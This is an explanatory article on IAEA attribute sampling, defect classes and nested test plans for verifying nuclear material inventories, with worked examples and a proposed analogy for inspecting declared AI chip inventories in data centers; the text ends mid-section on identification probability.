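# IAEA attribute sampling and defect classes as a model for inspecting AI chips

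## What nuclear inspectors check, and the comparison with chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspectors can't measure every drum of uranium powder and every fuel assembly, so they test a random sample and calculate how likely that sample was to expose a theft. They use quick tests to find containers that have been emptied and slower, more precise tests to find those missing only a little material.

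People who work on AI governance face a similar problem. If a government or company declared how many AI chips it keeps in its data centers, an outside inspector would need a way to check the declaration without taking every server apart.

### The declaration and the inspection

Safeguards are the technical means by which the IAEA verifies that states keep their promises. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) recounts that before the IAEA was founded in 1957, some countries that exported reactors and uranium sent their own inspectors to check what the buyers did with them. The IAEA gradually took over this work, and wrote its first procedures in 1959 for a single Japanese research reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended the agency's role to nearly the whole world by requiring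 every member state without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

The IAEA reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, or roughly two per location. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports a similar number for 2025, nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, along with more than 24,000 seals checked. Sampling matters so much to the IAEA because its inspectorate is small for the amount of material it watches.

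Most of the work is bookkeeping, and the operator of the plant does most of the bookkeeping. In its *Safeguards Glossary* the IAEA (2022) sets out who does what:

1. The operator divides the site into accounting areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Now and then it stops to take a physical inventory, which produces an itemised list of what is there.
2. The state collects these accounts and reports them to the IAEA.
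3. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports until they have one agreed set of figures. Then they go to the store with the item list and test whether the things on it are present and are what the list claims.

The third step needs measurements because a thief could remove plutonium from a can without altering the records. The records would still balance, and only measuring that can would reveal the loss. Counting items doesn't help much either, since the concealment methods the IAEA lists include replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another facility during the inspection.

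If the inspectors conclude that a state has broken its agreement, the Director General reports this to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A sampling result therefore has to be good enough to serve as evidence in a serious dispute between governments.

### Items, strata and amounts that matter

An *item* is the unit that the operator lists and the inspector samples and tests, such as a fuel assembly, a drum of uranium oxide or a can of plutonium. The IAEA calls a place where everything stays in sealed, unaltered units an *item facility*. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities. Their records should match the inventory exactly, and any discrepancy has to be investigated. Some plants also handle loose material, such as powder, gas or solution. Their records never match the measured inventory exactly,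 because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the pipes.

Inspectors sort items into *strata* and draw a separate random sample from each. Items in a stratum have similar physical and chemical properties, and their declared values rest on the same accounting method. In a store with 100 fresh fuel assemblies and 1,900 spent ones, a single random sample of 20 from the whole store would contain, on average, one fresh assembly, so it could easily miss tampering confined to the fresh fuel.

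The IAEA bases the amount of missing material an inspection should be able to detect on the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of *contained uranium-235*, though people often misread this as 25 kg of uranium. At 60% enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium, since 42 × 0.6 ≈ 25. These figures aren't critical masses, because they allow for losses in converting the material and machining it into weapon parts.

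The *goal amount*, written M, is the smallest total diversion an inspection is designed to detect. In nuclear work, M is commonly one significant quantity. Inspectors use M to work out the minimum number of items a thief would have to take material from, and that number goes into the formula for the sample size. If each can in a store holds 2 kg of plutonium, for example, a thief who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four cans.

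Inspections also have to be timely, because discovering a theft is of limited use once the thief has built a bomb. The IAEA therefore estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into weapon components. Its estimates are about 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave one month as its goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

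### Two kinds of test and three sizes of defect

An *attributes test* has a yes-or-no result. For example, an inspector might check whether a seal shows signs of tampering. Holding a radiation detector against a container is also an attributes test if the inspector checks only whether the emission falls within the expected range.

A *variables test* measures a quantity on a continuous scale and compares it with the declared value. Examples include weighing a drum and sending a small sample of its powder to a laboratory to determine the uranium concentration. For these tests, the inspector has to know how accurate the instrument is. If a drum declared at 100 kg weighs 99.9 kg on a scale that routinely errs by 0.2 kg, the difference is not evidence that material is missing.

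The IAEA uses the term *defect* for a difference between the measured and declared values that is larger than measurement error can explain. In computing, the word usually means that something is broken, but here an item that works perfectly is defective if it doesn't match its declaration. A burnt-out chip that the operator has listed as burnt out is not a defect.

The IAEA distinguishes three levels:

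- A **gross defect** is an item from which all or most of the declared material is missing.
- A **partial defect** is an item from which a substantial fraction is missing while some remains.
- A **bias defect** is an item from which only a small fraction is missing.

The levels follow from the different ways a thief could take the material. If the store has 200 of the 2 kg cans, a thief who wants 8 kg can empty four cans, take half the contents of eight, or take 100 grams from each of eighty. In the first case, a crude radiation check would expose any of the emptied cans, but an inspector who opens one can at random has only a 2% chance of picking one of them. In the last case, the chance of picking a tampered can is 40%, but the inspector needs an instrument that can reliably detect a 5% shortfall. An inspection plan has to cover the whole range because the inspector doesn't know in advance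 which method the thief used.

### Correct and complete

These checks test whether a declaration is *correct*, meaning that the listed items are present and as described, but not whether it is *complete*. Inspectors draw their sample from the list, so they can't select an item the operator never listed, even if they test every item that is listed.

IAEA inspections used to concentrate on declared material at declared sites. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a state under comprehensive safeguards, had been running a secret weapons programme. In response, the agency began a reform in 1993, Programme 93+2, to get better at checking that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which states give inspectors more information and wider access. The tools for checking completeness are quite different from a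 sampling plan. They include satellite images, export and import records, and cotton swipes that pick up microscopic particles from surfaces.

Completeness also takes much longer to establish. The agency's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that *all* nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the IAEA's Board that 75 states had received that finding and that the agency was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force.

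Iran shows failures of both completeness and correctness. The IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which were part of a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. No sample of Iran's declared stocks, however large, could have revealed them. The correctness failure came from inspectors' lack of access to declared material, not from a missing declaration or faulty statistics. The FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the British, French, German and American governments from June 2026, says the agency could reach no conclusion for 2025 about declared material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran had enriched uranium to at most 60%, so this stock held up to 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

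### Accelerators and a declared inventory

In computing, an *accelerator* is a processor built for AI workloads, not a particle accelerator. It performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and has fast memory mounted beside it. The usual reference model is Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip originally developed for graphics).

Accelerators sit inside several layers of other hardware. A typical H100 server is a metal case with eight of them on one board, each under a heat sink or a cooling plate. Operators stack the servers in racks and fill halls with racks. In some newer Nvidia systems, one rack holds 72 accelerators, wired together so they work almost as one machine. An inspector who walks down the aisle sees the fronts of servers and many cables. To read the markings on a chip, somebody has to shut the server down, pull it out and take off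 the cooling. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem with fuel assemblies stored in baskets. For these, the IAEA uses a two-stage plan that samples the baskets first and then the assemblies inside them.

The item in a data center could be the chip, the server or the rack, and whoever writes the rules has to choose. Even "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so an honest declaration could be off by a factor of two if it didn't specify whether it counted pieces of silicon or packages.

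A declared inventory would have much the same columns as the list for a fuel store:

| Entry | Fuel store | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Number of the assembly | Serial number of the chip |
| Type | Fresh or spent fuel, reactor type | Model, for example H100 |
| Location | Position in the pool or vault | Building, rack, server and slot |
| Declared content | Grams of uranium and of uranium-235 | Specification: memory, computing speed, speed of the links to other chips |

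Such an inventory regime is a proposal. As of late 2026, no state declares its accelerators to an international inspectorate, and no body has access rights for chips comparable to the IAEA's for nuclear material. The nuclear precedent is also weakest in the United States and China, which hold most of the world's accelerators. Both are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA inspects their civilian plants only under voluntary offers, in which the state lists the eligible facilities and the agency chooses among them.

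The comparison is still worth trying because a data center is much like an item facility. Its contents are discrete, numbered units that keep their identity, and the records should match what is in the racks exactly. An operator might cheat by leaving a slot empty, installing a weaker model than the one listed, or overstating what a chip can do, and these plausibly correspond to gross, partial and bias defects.

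Other parts of the nuclear method have no obvious counterpart for chips. The significant quantity is based on the physics of a bomb, and there is no agreed number of missing AI chips that would matter in the same way. It is also not clear what quick test inspectors could use. Plutonium gives off radiation whether or not its owner cooperates, whereas a chip usually reports its model and serial number through software that the operator runs. Even a perfect inventory check would show only where the chips are, not what anyone computes on them.

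The sampling mathematics used for drums and fuel assemblies also applies to chips. It requires a goal amount, a truly random draw from a list of the items, and tests with a measured probability of recognising a defective item. Whether the method works for chips depends on whether inspectors can meet these requirements.

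## Theory: how many items to sample

To decide how many items to test, the IAEA applies one short formula to each stratum separately:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to the next whole number

N is the number of items in the stratum and n is the number the inspector tests. β is the non-detection probability, the risk the inspector accepts of missing a theft of the goal amount, M. D is the smallest number of items a thief must empty to collect M. If every item holds the same quantity x, D is M/x rounded up.

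The formula assumes that the test always recognises a defective item, so an inspector can miss the theft only by drawing a sample in which every item is intact. Real tests sometimes miss defective items, and inspectors allow for this by dividing the sample among several kinds of test.

### The chance of drawing only intact items

Suppose a store holds 20 cans, a thief has emptied four of them, and an inspector tests five at random. The first can is intact with probability 16/20. If it is, 15 of the other 19 cans are intact, so the second is intact with probability 15/19, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 28% chance that the inspector finds nothing wrong.

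Statisticians call this the *hypergeometric* distribution, which applies when each item drawn stays out of the pool. In general:

P(no defect in the sample) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

This expression is awkward to solve for n, but the same probability can be calculated by going through the four emptied cans instead of the inspector's five draws. The inspector leaves 15 of the 20 cans untested, so the first emptied can is missed with probability 15/20. If each earlier one is missed, the second is missed with probability 14/19, the third with 13/18 and the fourth with 12/17. The product is again 28%. Written this way, it has D factors, each slightly smaller than the one before.

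The IAEA's approximation replaces each of these factors with the first one, 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing every defect is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Since the first factor is the largest, the approximation overstates the chance of a miss. For the 20 cans, it gives 32% instead of 28%. The sample is therefore never too small, but it can be larger than necessary, especially when the thief has to empty a large share of the store. If a thief needs 10 of the 20 cans and β is 0.05, the formula gives a sample of six, although four would be enough.

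In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives a closer approximation for such cases:

n ≈ ½(1 − β^(1/D))(2N − D + 1)

This amounts to using the middle factor of the product in place of the first. The IAEA also notes that the sample never needs to exceed N − D + 1 items, because only N − D items are intact.

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that in every case relevant to safeguards, the IAEA's simple formula gave either the same sample size as the exact calculation or one at most three items larger. They think the exact calculation is worth the small extra effort where samples are expensive. Saving three laboratory analyses would matter much more in a sample of ten than in a sample of several hundred.

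Other approximations are less safe. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, found that those used in audits of nuclear material can give a sample that is too large, which wastes the auditor's time, or too small, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. Wendelberger worked with American rules that specify a rate of defects to detect, and a rate can correspond to a fractional number of items, as when 3% of 250 items is 7.5. The IAEA avoids this by starting from an amount of material and rounding D up.

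### A plant with 12,000 items

The IAEA's manual has an example from a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The stratum of incoming material contains 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each. The goal amount is 1,500 kg, and the inspector accepts a 5% risk of missing a theft of that size. The calculation goes as follows:

1. To collect 1,500 kg, a thief has to empty 1,500 / 20 = 75 items, so D = 75.
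2. The 75th root of 0.05 is about 0.9608.
3. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.0392, the fraction of the stratum that the inspector has to test.
4. Multiplying by 12,000, without rounding the earlier steps, gives 469.87. The inspector tests 470 items.

Testing 4% of the items gives a 95% chance of catching a thief who has emptied only 0.6% of them. A random sample of 470 contains, on average, about three of the 75 emptied items, so it will rarely contain none. The exact hypergeometric calculation gives 469 items, one fewer than the approximation.

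A smaller example in the manual shows the effect of rounding D. There are 360 containers, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium, and the goal amount is 8 kg. Dividing 8 by 0.375 gives 21.33. The manual used this fraction as D and got a sample of 48 containers. The current rule, in the IAEA's glossary, rounds D up to 22 because 21 containers hold slightly less than 8 kg. The sample is then 46.

All of this depends on the operator being unable to predict which items the inspector will pick. If the inspector always took every 25th item on the list, the operator could empty 75 of the others with no risk of detection.

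### One defect is enough

The IAEA treats a single defective item in the sample as detection, a rule called *zero acceptance*. Factory quality control often allows some defects, so a buyer may accept a batch of light bulbs with one or two duds in the sample.

The IAEA chose zero acceptance to keep samples small. An inspector who tolerates one defect needs a sample large enough that it will probably include at least two emptied items if there has been a theft. In the 12,000-item stratum, that would raise the sample from 470 items to about 740 for the same 95% chance of detection.

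The drawback is that sampling also detects honest mistakes. If a clerk entered the wrong weight for five of the 12,000 items, a sample of 470 would include at least one of them about 18% of the time. Statistical detection is therefore the start of an inquiry. The manual describes three possible responses. Inspectors could test the whole stratum and correct the records, though the IAEA considers this generally impossible. They could give the operator a chance to improve the records and come back soon. Most likely, they would estimate how much such errors could affect the accounts of the whole plant. The IAEA also has follow-up plans for calculating an additional sample after inspectors find a defect.

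When it plans sample sizes, the IAEA assumes that somebody has falsified the records deliberately and as cleverly as possible. It knows that many discrepancies are innocent, but it wants a sample large enough for the worst case.

### Why the thief empties each item

With a perfect test, the thief's best strategy is to touch as few items as possible, and that means emptying each one completely.

As with the 2 kg cans of plutonium, a sample is more likely to include an affected item when the theft is spread over more items. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, where a thief can get 8 kg by emptying four assemblies or by taking one fuel pin, a thin rod, from each of 384. A random sample of 100 assemblies has a 15% chance of including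 at least one of the four, but is practically certain to include at least one of the 384.

The formula uses the smallest possible D because a sample large enough to catch a thief who empties four assemblies is more than large enough to include a tampered assembly if the thief spreads the theft across more of them.

The argument weakens when the test can miss small shortfalls. Joyce and colleagues note that neither extreme is then always the thief's best choice. The IAEA has also traditionally assumed *equal diversion*, meaning that the thief takes the same amount from every item he tampers with. According to Joyce and colleagues, it assumes this because it keeps the mathematics simple and because unequal amounts supposedly don't change the detection probability much.

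### The defective fraction drives the sample size

When D is more than a handful, β^(1/D) is close to 1 + (ln β)/D, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting this into the formula gives a useful rule of thumb:

n ≈ −ln β / (D/N)

For a 95% chance of detection, −ln β is about 3, so the inspector needs roughly 3 divided by the defective fraction. The number of items in the stratum appears only as part of that fraction. These sample sizes come from the full formula with β = 0.05:

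| Items in the stratum | Emptied items | Defective fraction | Items to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 259 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 296 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 2,589 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 30 |

If 1% of items are defective, a stratum 100 times larger needs only 41 more tests, but in a stratum of 10,000 items, reducing the defective fraction from 10% to 0.1% raises the sample from 30 to 2,589.

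The plant in the IAEA's manual has a second large stratum of 47,760 items weighing 5 kg each, about four times as many items as the first. To get 1,500 kg, a thief would have to empty 300 of these lighter items, again about 0.6% of the stratum. So the sample is 475, almost the same as for the stratum of 12,000 items.

A large inventory takes little effort to inspect only if the goal amount grows with it. If the plant doubled its stock of 20 kg items to 24,000 and the goal amount stayed at 1,500 kg, the thief would still need only 75 items. The defective fraction would halve, and the sample would rise to 940.

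The number of items to sample can therefore depend more on the chosen goal amount and detection probability than on anything about the plant. Sorenson, McSweeney and colleagues (1977), in *Independent Verification of a Material Balance at a LEU Fuel Fabrication Plant*, planned inspections for a model plant with 74,304 items in its new inventory. Detecting the loss of 1,000 kg of uranium with 95% probability required testing 1,096 items, while detecting the loss of 10,000 kg with 50% probability required only 49. Both are legitimate sampling plans for the same plant, so a statement that inspectors "sampled the inventory" means little without the goal amount and detection probability.

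The same study also considered what to count as an item. About 50,000 of the plant's items were fuel rods already fitted into some 800 assemblies, so an inspector could sample either individual rods or whole assemblies. For goal amounts above 1,000 kg, the number to test was essentially the same, so if 150 rods were needed, about 150 assemblies were too. This is because stealing a given weight disturbs about the same fraction of the items whether the thief takes single rods or whole assemblies. Sorenson and colleagues still recommend inspecting rods if the worry is that someone has replaced them with dummies.

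### Low, medium and high verification levels

The IAEA commonly uses three settings for 1 − β, which it calls *verification levels*. Applied to the stratum of 12,000 items with 75 emptied ones, they give these sample sizes:

| Verification level | Intended detection probability | β | Items to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.8 | 36 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | 111 |
| High | 90% | 0.1 | 363 |

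The manual's example used a 95% detection probability, slightly stricter than today's high level of 90%. Going from 90% to 95% takes another 107 tests, almost as many as the whole medium-level sample.

At the high level, if the goal amount is missing from the stratum, the sample has at least a 90% chance of including a defective item. This is easily confused with the probability that nothing is missing after a clean inspection, which also depends on how likely a theft was beforehand. If inspectors thought there was one chance in 100 that the goal amount was missing, a clean inspection at the high level would reduce that to about one in 1,000. A clean inspection at the low level would reduce it only to about one in 125.

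The percentages also apply only if the test is perfect. The IAEA warns that an inspection's actual detection probability can be lower than the verification level, because the instruments may miss some of the defective items that inspectors select.

A low-level inspection has a 20% chance of finding an emptied item, but the chance grows with repeated visits. If the emptied items stay where they are and inspectors draw a fresh sample each time, five such inspections have a 67% chance of finding at least one. But the thief would have had the material since before the first visit. This is a serious weakness for plutonium metal, which takes only days to turn into weapon components.

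### A theft spread over several strata

Each stratum's sample is large enough to detect the full goal amount missing from that stratum alone. A thief might try to avoid detection by taking a little from each stratum. In the 12,000-item stratum, the 470-item sample has a 95% chance of detecting a theft of 1,500 kg, but only a 78% chance for 750 kg and 26% for 150 kg.

The IAEA's manual shows why a thief gains nothing by spreading the theft across strata. With these sample sizes, the chance of missing an amount m taken from one stratum is about β^(m/M). The thief escapes detection only if inspectors miss the theft in every stratum, so the chances multiply and the exponents add. If the amounts sum to M, the overall chance of missing the theft is again about β.

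The example plant has seven strata, and the inspector tests 994 items in all. In one of the manual's scenarios, the thief takes 600 kg from each of the two largest strata and the remaining 300 kg from three smaller ones. The chances of a miss in the five strata are 30%, 30%, 74%, 85% and 78%, so the chance of missing the theft in all five is their product, 4.4%. Two other ways of dividing the 1,500 kg give 4.9% and 4.3%. All three are just under 5% because the inspector rounds every sample size up.

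The manual also derives the sample sizes from game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other's choices. The thief divides the theft among the strata to maximize the chance that the inspector misses it, and the inspector sets the sample sizes to minimize that maximum chance. Each stratum's sample size is then roughly proportional to the amount of uranium in it. The two large strata get samples of 479 and 477 items, compared with 470 and 475 from the ordinary formula, and the sample sizes for the small strata don't change.

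The agreement is reassuring because the ordinary formula does not account for the thief's choice between strata. Once the goal amount and β are fixed, differences in the cost of testing have practically no effect on the solution, because an inspector who tested less in an expensive stratum would make theft from that stratum harder to detect.

### When items hold different amounts

The formula treats every item in a stratum as holding the average amount. A thief who can read the inventory list would take the fullest items and so need fewer than the formula assumes.

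Suppose the 12,000 items still average 20 kg, but 1,200 of them hold 38 kg each and the other 10,800 hold 18 kg each. The thief can collect 1,500 kg from 40 of the heavy items instead of 75 average ones. Sampling 470 items from the whole stratum would then detect the theft only 80% of the time, rather than the 95% the inspector calculated.

IAEA statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, found that the assumption of equal contents is generally wrong to some extent. They looked first at strata in which the weights cluster around a few values, as in the example above, and then at more general scatter, for which they derived adjusted sample sizes against a thief who follows a specific strategy.

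Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) returned to this question in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*. They modelled the mass of each item as a random variable and assumed that the operator empties as few items as possible to collect one significant quantity. Because the masses vary, the number of emptied items, D, is no longer fixed, and neither is the sample size needed to reach a given selection probability. They therefore used the average sample size to measure cost and the average selection probability achieved to measure effectiveness.

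When the declared weights show the differences, inspectors can solve most of the problem by dividing the stratum. In the example, they would treat the heavy and light items as separate strata and apply the formula to each. They would then test 87 of the 1,200 heavy items and 379 of the 10,800 light ones, 466 in total. The detection probability returns to about 95% with four fewer tests than before, because the inspectors test the heavy items at about twice the rate of the light ones.

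## Theory: dividing the sample between cheap and costly tests

The 470-item sample at the fuel plant gives a 95% chance of detection only if the test identifies every tampered item. An inspector who only tips each container to feel whether it is roughly as heavy as listed would notice an empty one, but probably not one that had lost a quarter of its uranium. A thief who knew this could take 5 kg from each of 300 containers. The sample would include about 12 of them, and the inspector would tip all 12 without noticing anything.

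The IAEA uses the cheap test on most of the sample and a precise test on a small part of it. Measuring all 470 items precisely would also solve the problem, but a precise measurement can mean taking powder from a container and sending it to a laboratory. Combining the two tests works because a thief who wants to stay below the cheap test's detection limit has to tamper with many more items.

### The rule for the precise test

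The IAEA (1982) describes the cheap test with a number, γ (gamma), a fraction of an item's declared content. For planning, it assumes that the test detects every shortfall larger than γ and none that are smaller.

If each item holds an amount x, a thief can take up to γx from it without the cheap test revealing the loss. To collect the goal amount M, he then has to tamper with at least M/(γx) items. Putting this number into the basic sampling formula gives the number of items that need the precise test:

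n = N(1 − β^(γx/M)), rounded up

For the 12,000 items at the fuel plant, the manual sets γ at 0.2. With the same goal amount and β as before, the calculation is:

1. The thief can take up to 0.2 × 20 = 4 kg from each item.
2. To collect 1,500 kg, he has to tamper with 1,500 / 4 = 375 items.
3. The formula gives 95.48, so the inspector measures 96 items precisely.

The plan therefore has 470 cheap tests and 96 precise ones, with each sample matched to one kind of theft. If the thief empties 75 items, the cheap tests include about three of them on average. If he takes 4 kg from each of 375 items, the precise tests also include about three.

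The thief gains nothing by combining the two methods. He could take the same 1,500 kg by emptying 38 containers and removing 4 kg from each of 185 others. The chance that the cheap tests miss all 38 emptied containers is about 22%, and the chance that the precise tests miss all 185 others is about 23%. He escapes only if both happen, so his chance of escaping is about 5%.

### Choosing γ

For a test without a numerical result, γ is a matter of judgement. For example, the IAEA suggests 0.5 for the tipping test, arguing that an inspector would notice if a container held less than half of what it should.

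If the cheap test gives a number, the IAEA suggests setting γ at four times the relative measurement error. This error is the standard deviation of the difference between the operator's and the inspector's measurements, as a fraction of the item's content. Most of it usually comes from the inspector's instrument, because the cheap test is less accurate than the operator's measurement. An error of 5% gives the γ of 0.2 used at the fuel plant.

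The IAEA advises inspectors who are unsure about γ to choose a higher value, because a value that is too high only leads to more precise measurements than they need, while one that is too low makes some thefts less likely to be detected than planned. Suppose the inspectors at the fuel plant planned with a γ of 0.2, but their cheap test was no better than tipping. A thief could then take 10 kg from each of 150 items, and the 96 precise tests would have only a 70% chance of including at least one of those items.

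The cheap test is much more accurate in the manual's plutonium stratum, where the inspector uses it 48 times. With γ at 0.04, a thief can take only 15 grams from each 0.375 kg container without the test revealing it. For the goal amount of 8 kg, the formula gives 2.02, which the inspector rounds up to three precise measurements.

Nobody could steal 8 kg from this stratum in 15-gram portions, because taking 15 grams from all 360 containers yields only 5.4 kg. The IAEA still recommends about three precise measurements per stratum as a working minimum, because it also uses the results for other purposes and a single comparison with the operator's figure provides little information.

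### Smaller thefts need fewer tests and better instruments

The subtler theft needs the smaller sample because it affects more items. For the 12,000 items at the fuel plant, the formula gives these numbers:

| Taken from each item | Items tampered with | Items to test | Largest acceptable measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (100%) | 75 | 470 | 25% |
| 10 kg (50%) | 150 | 238 | 12.5% |
| 4 kg (20%) | 375 | 96 | 5% |
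| 2 kg (10%) | 750 | 48 | 2.5% |
| 1 kg (5%) | 1,500 | 24 | 1.25% |
| 0.2 kg (1%) | 7,500 | 5 | 0.25% |

The last column applies the IAEA's convention in reverse, so the error is a quarter of the shortfall. Each time the thief halves the amount he takes from an item, the inspector needs about half as many tests, but the instrument has to be twice as accurate.

The same would be true if an operator slightly overstated the specifications of thousands of chips. A small random sample would almost certainly include a misreported chip, so the hard part would be finding a test good enough to recognise it.

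### Nested sampling plans

A precise test also reveals an empty container, so an item that gets the precise test doesn't need the cheap one. At the fuel plant, the inspector can select 470 items, measure 96 of them precisely and use the cheap test on the other 374. The IAEA calls this a *nested* sampling plan. It divides one sample among two or three tests and uses as few of the most precise measurements as possible.

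With three tests, the inspector starts with the most precise one and works backwards. Suppose the fuel plant's inspectors also have a test of intermediate quality that misses shortfalls below 4%:

1. The laboratory has to find thefts of less than 4% per item. The formula with γ = 0.04 gives 20 items.
2. The laboratory and the intermediate test together have to find thefts of less than 20%. This takes 96 items, so the intermediate test gets 96 − 20 = 76.
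3. All three tests together have to find emptied items. This takes 470 items, which leaves 374 for the cheap test.

The third test reduces the number of laboratory analyses from 96 to 20 without changing the total.

Inspectors can sometimes make only a limited number of precise measurements in a visit. The IAEA calls a plan that starts from such limits an *optimized* plan. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes a software toolkit whose algorithms search for the mix of tests that reaches the required detection probability with the least inspection time, shipping, laboratory work and disruption to the plant.

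### A three-test plan for spent fuel

Even the best allocation can be too much work. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) calculated a nested plan for a pond like the one Joyce and colleagues imagined. The pond holds 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors have three instruments. Two of them, a handheld viewer and a digital camera, pick up the faint glow that spent fuel produces in water. The third is a ring-shaped scanner that inspectors lower into the pond and that uses gamma rays to find individual missing pins. For a 90% detection probability, the plan is:

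| Instrument | Smallest theft it reveals | Assemblies to test | Time for an experienced inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | All 96 pins | 172 | 9 minutes |
| Camera | 29 pins | 543 | 9 hours |
| Scanner | 1 pin | 379 | 44 hours |

The number of scans depends on the case where a thief takes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, one fewer per assembly than the camera can detect. The camera is needed to detect a thief who takes all but one pin from each of five assemblies, because one remaining pin is enough for an assembly to pass the viewer's test.

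The measurements alone take about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. They also show that a large number of less precise tests can fail to make up for too few precise ones. In a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, inspectors who scanned 20 assemblies and used the viewer on the other 1,980 would test the whole pond but have only about a 3% chance of catching a thief who left one pin in each of three assemblies.

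An intermediate instrument helps much more. For the same pond and a 90% detection probability, a plan with only the viewer and the scanner needs 1,072 scans. Replacing the viewer with the camera reduces this to 560.

These plans treat each instrument as giving a yes-or-no result at a fixed threshold, and Krieger and colleagues warn that the sample sizes depend heavily on those thresholds. The plans also do not account for a thief who replaces the stolen pins with dummies that give a similar signal.

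### Uneven thefts

The plans also assume equal diversion, meaning that the thief takes the same amount from each assembly he targets. Krieger and colleagues tested an uneven theft against a plan designed for a 50% detection probability, in a pond of 2,000 assemblies that each contain 2 kg of plutonium. The thief takes four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of ten others. Inspectors following the plan would detect this theft 91% of the time, so the thief is more likely to be caught than he would be with the best equal diversion.

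They report a lower figure, 85%, if inspectors choose the assemblies for the camera before those for the scanner. That calculation seems mistaken, because it leaves out the chance that the scanner finds one of the ten assemblies with 30 missing pins. Including this chance gives 91% in either order.

Dividing a theft between two strata can give the thief a small advantage when a few items are enough for the goal amount. In another of their examples, a pond has 217 assemblies with 1.5 kg of plutonium each and 297 with 3 kg each, and each group has its own plan for 90% detection. A thief who takes 2 kg from the first group and 6 kg from the second faces only an 88% chance of detection. The chance falls because he has to tamper with whole assemblies. Taking the full goal amount of 8 kg from the second group requires at least three assemblies, but taking 6 kg requires only two, so he gets three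 quarters of the goal amount from two thirds as many assemblies. Seven more tests in each group bring the detection probability back to 90% for every split in whole kilograms.

### Combining selection and identification

Real tests don't change from useless to perfect at a fixed threshold. An inspection's chance of detecting a theft depends on the *selection probability* (that the sample includes a tampered item) and the *identification probability* (that the test recognises it).

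Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, combine the two in one formula for the chance that an inspection finds nothing:

P(no defect found) = A₀B₀ + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …

Aᵢ, given by the hypergeometric distribution, is the chance that the sample contains exactly i tampered items. Bᵢ is the chance that the test misses all i of them. If measurement errors are independent and the identification probability is p, then Bᵢ = (1 − p)^i.

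Consider again the store of 20 cans from which the inspector picks five. This time the thief has taken only part of the contents of four cans, and the test recognises a tampered can half the time:

| Tampered cans in the sample | Probability (A) | Chance that the test misses them all (B) | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2% | 100% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 47.0% | 50% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 25% | 5.4% |
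| 3 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 6.25% | less than 0.1% |

The last column adds up to 57%, so the detection probability is 43%. With a perfect test it would be 72%. Multiplying 72% by the 50% identification probability gives 36%, which is too low because some samples contain two or more tampered cans and so give the test more than one chance to succeed.

### The IAEA's current calculation

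Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set out the calculation that the IAEA uses for a single stratum with up to three tests. Inspectors treat an item as defective if it measures more than three standard deviations below its declared value. If s is the missing share of the item and δ is the relative error of the test, the identification probability is:

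P = 1 − Φ((3δ − s) / (δ(1 − s)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The factor 1 − s appears because the error is proportional to the amount actually in the item, which is less than declared.

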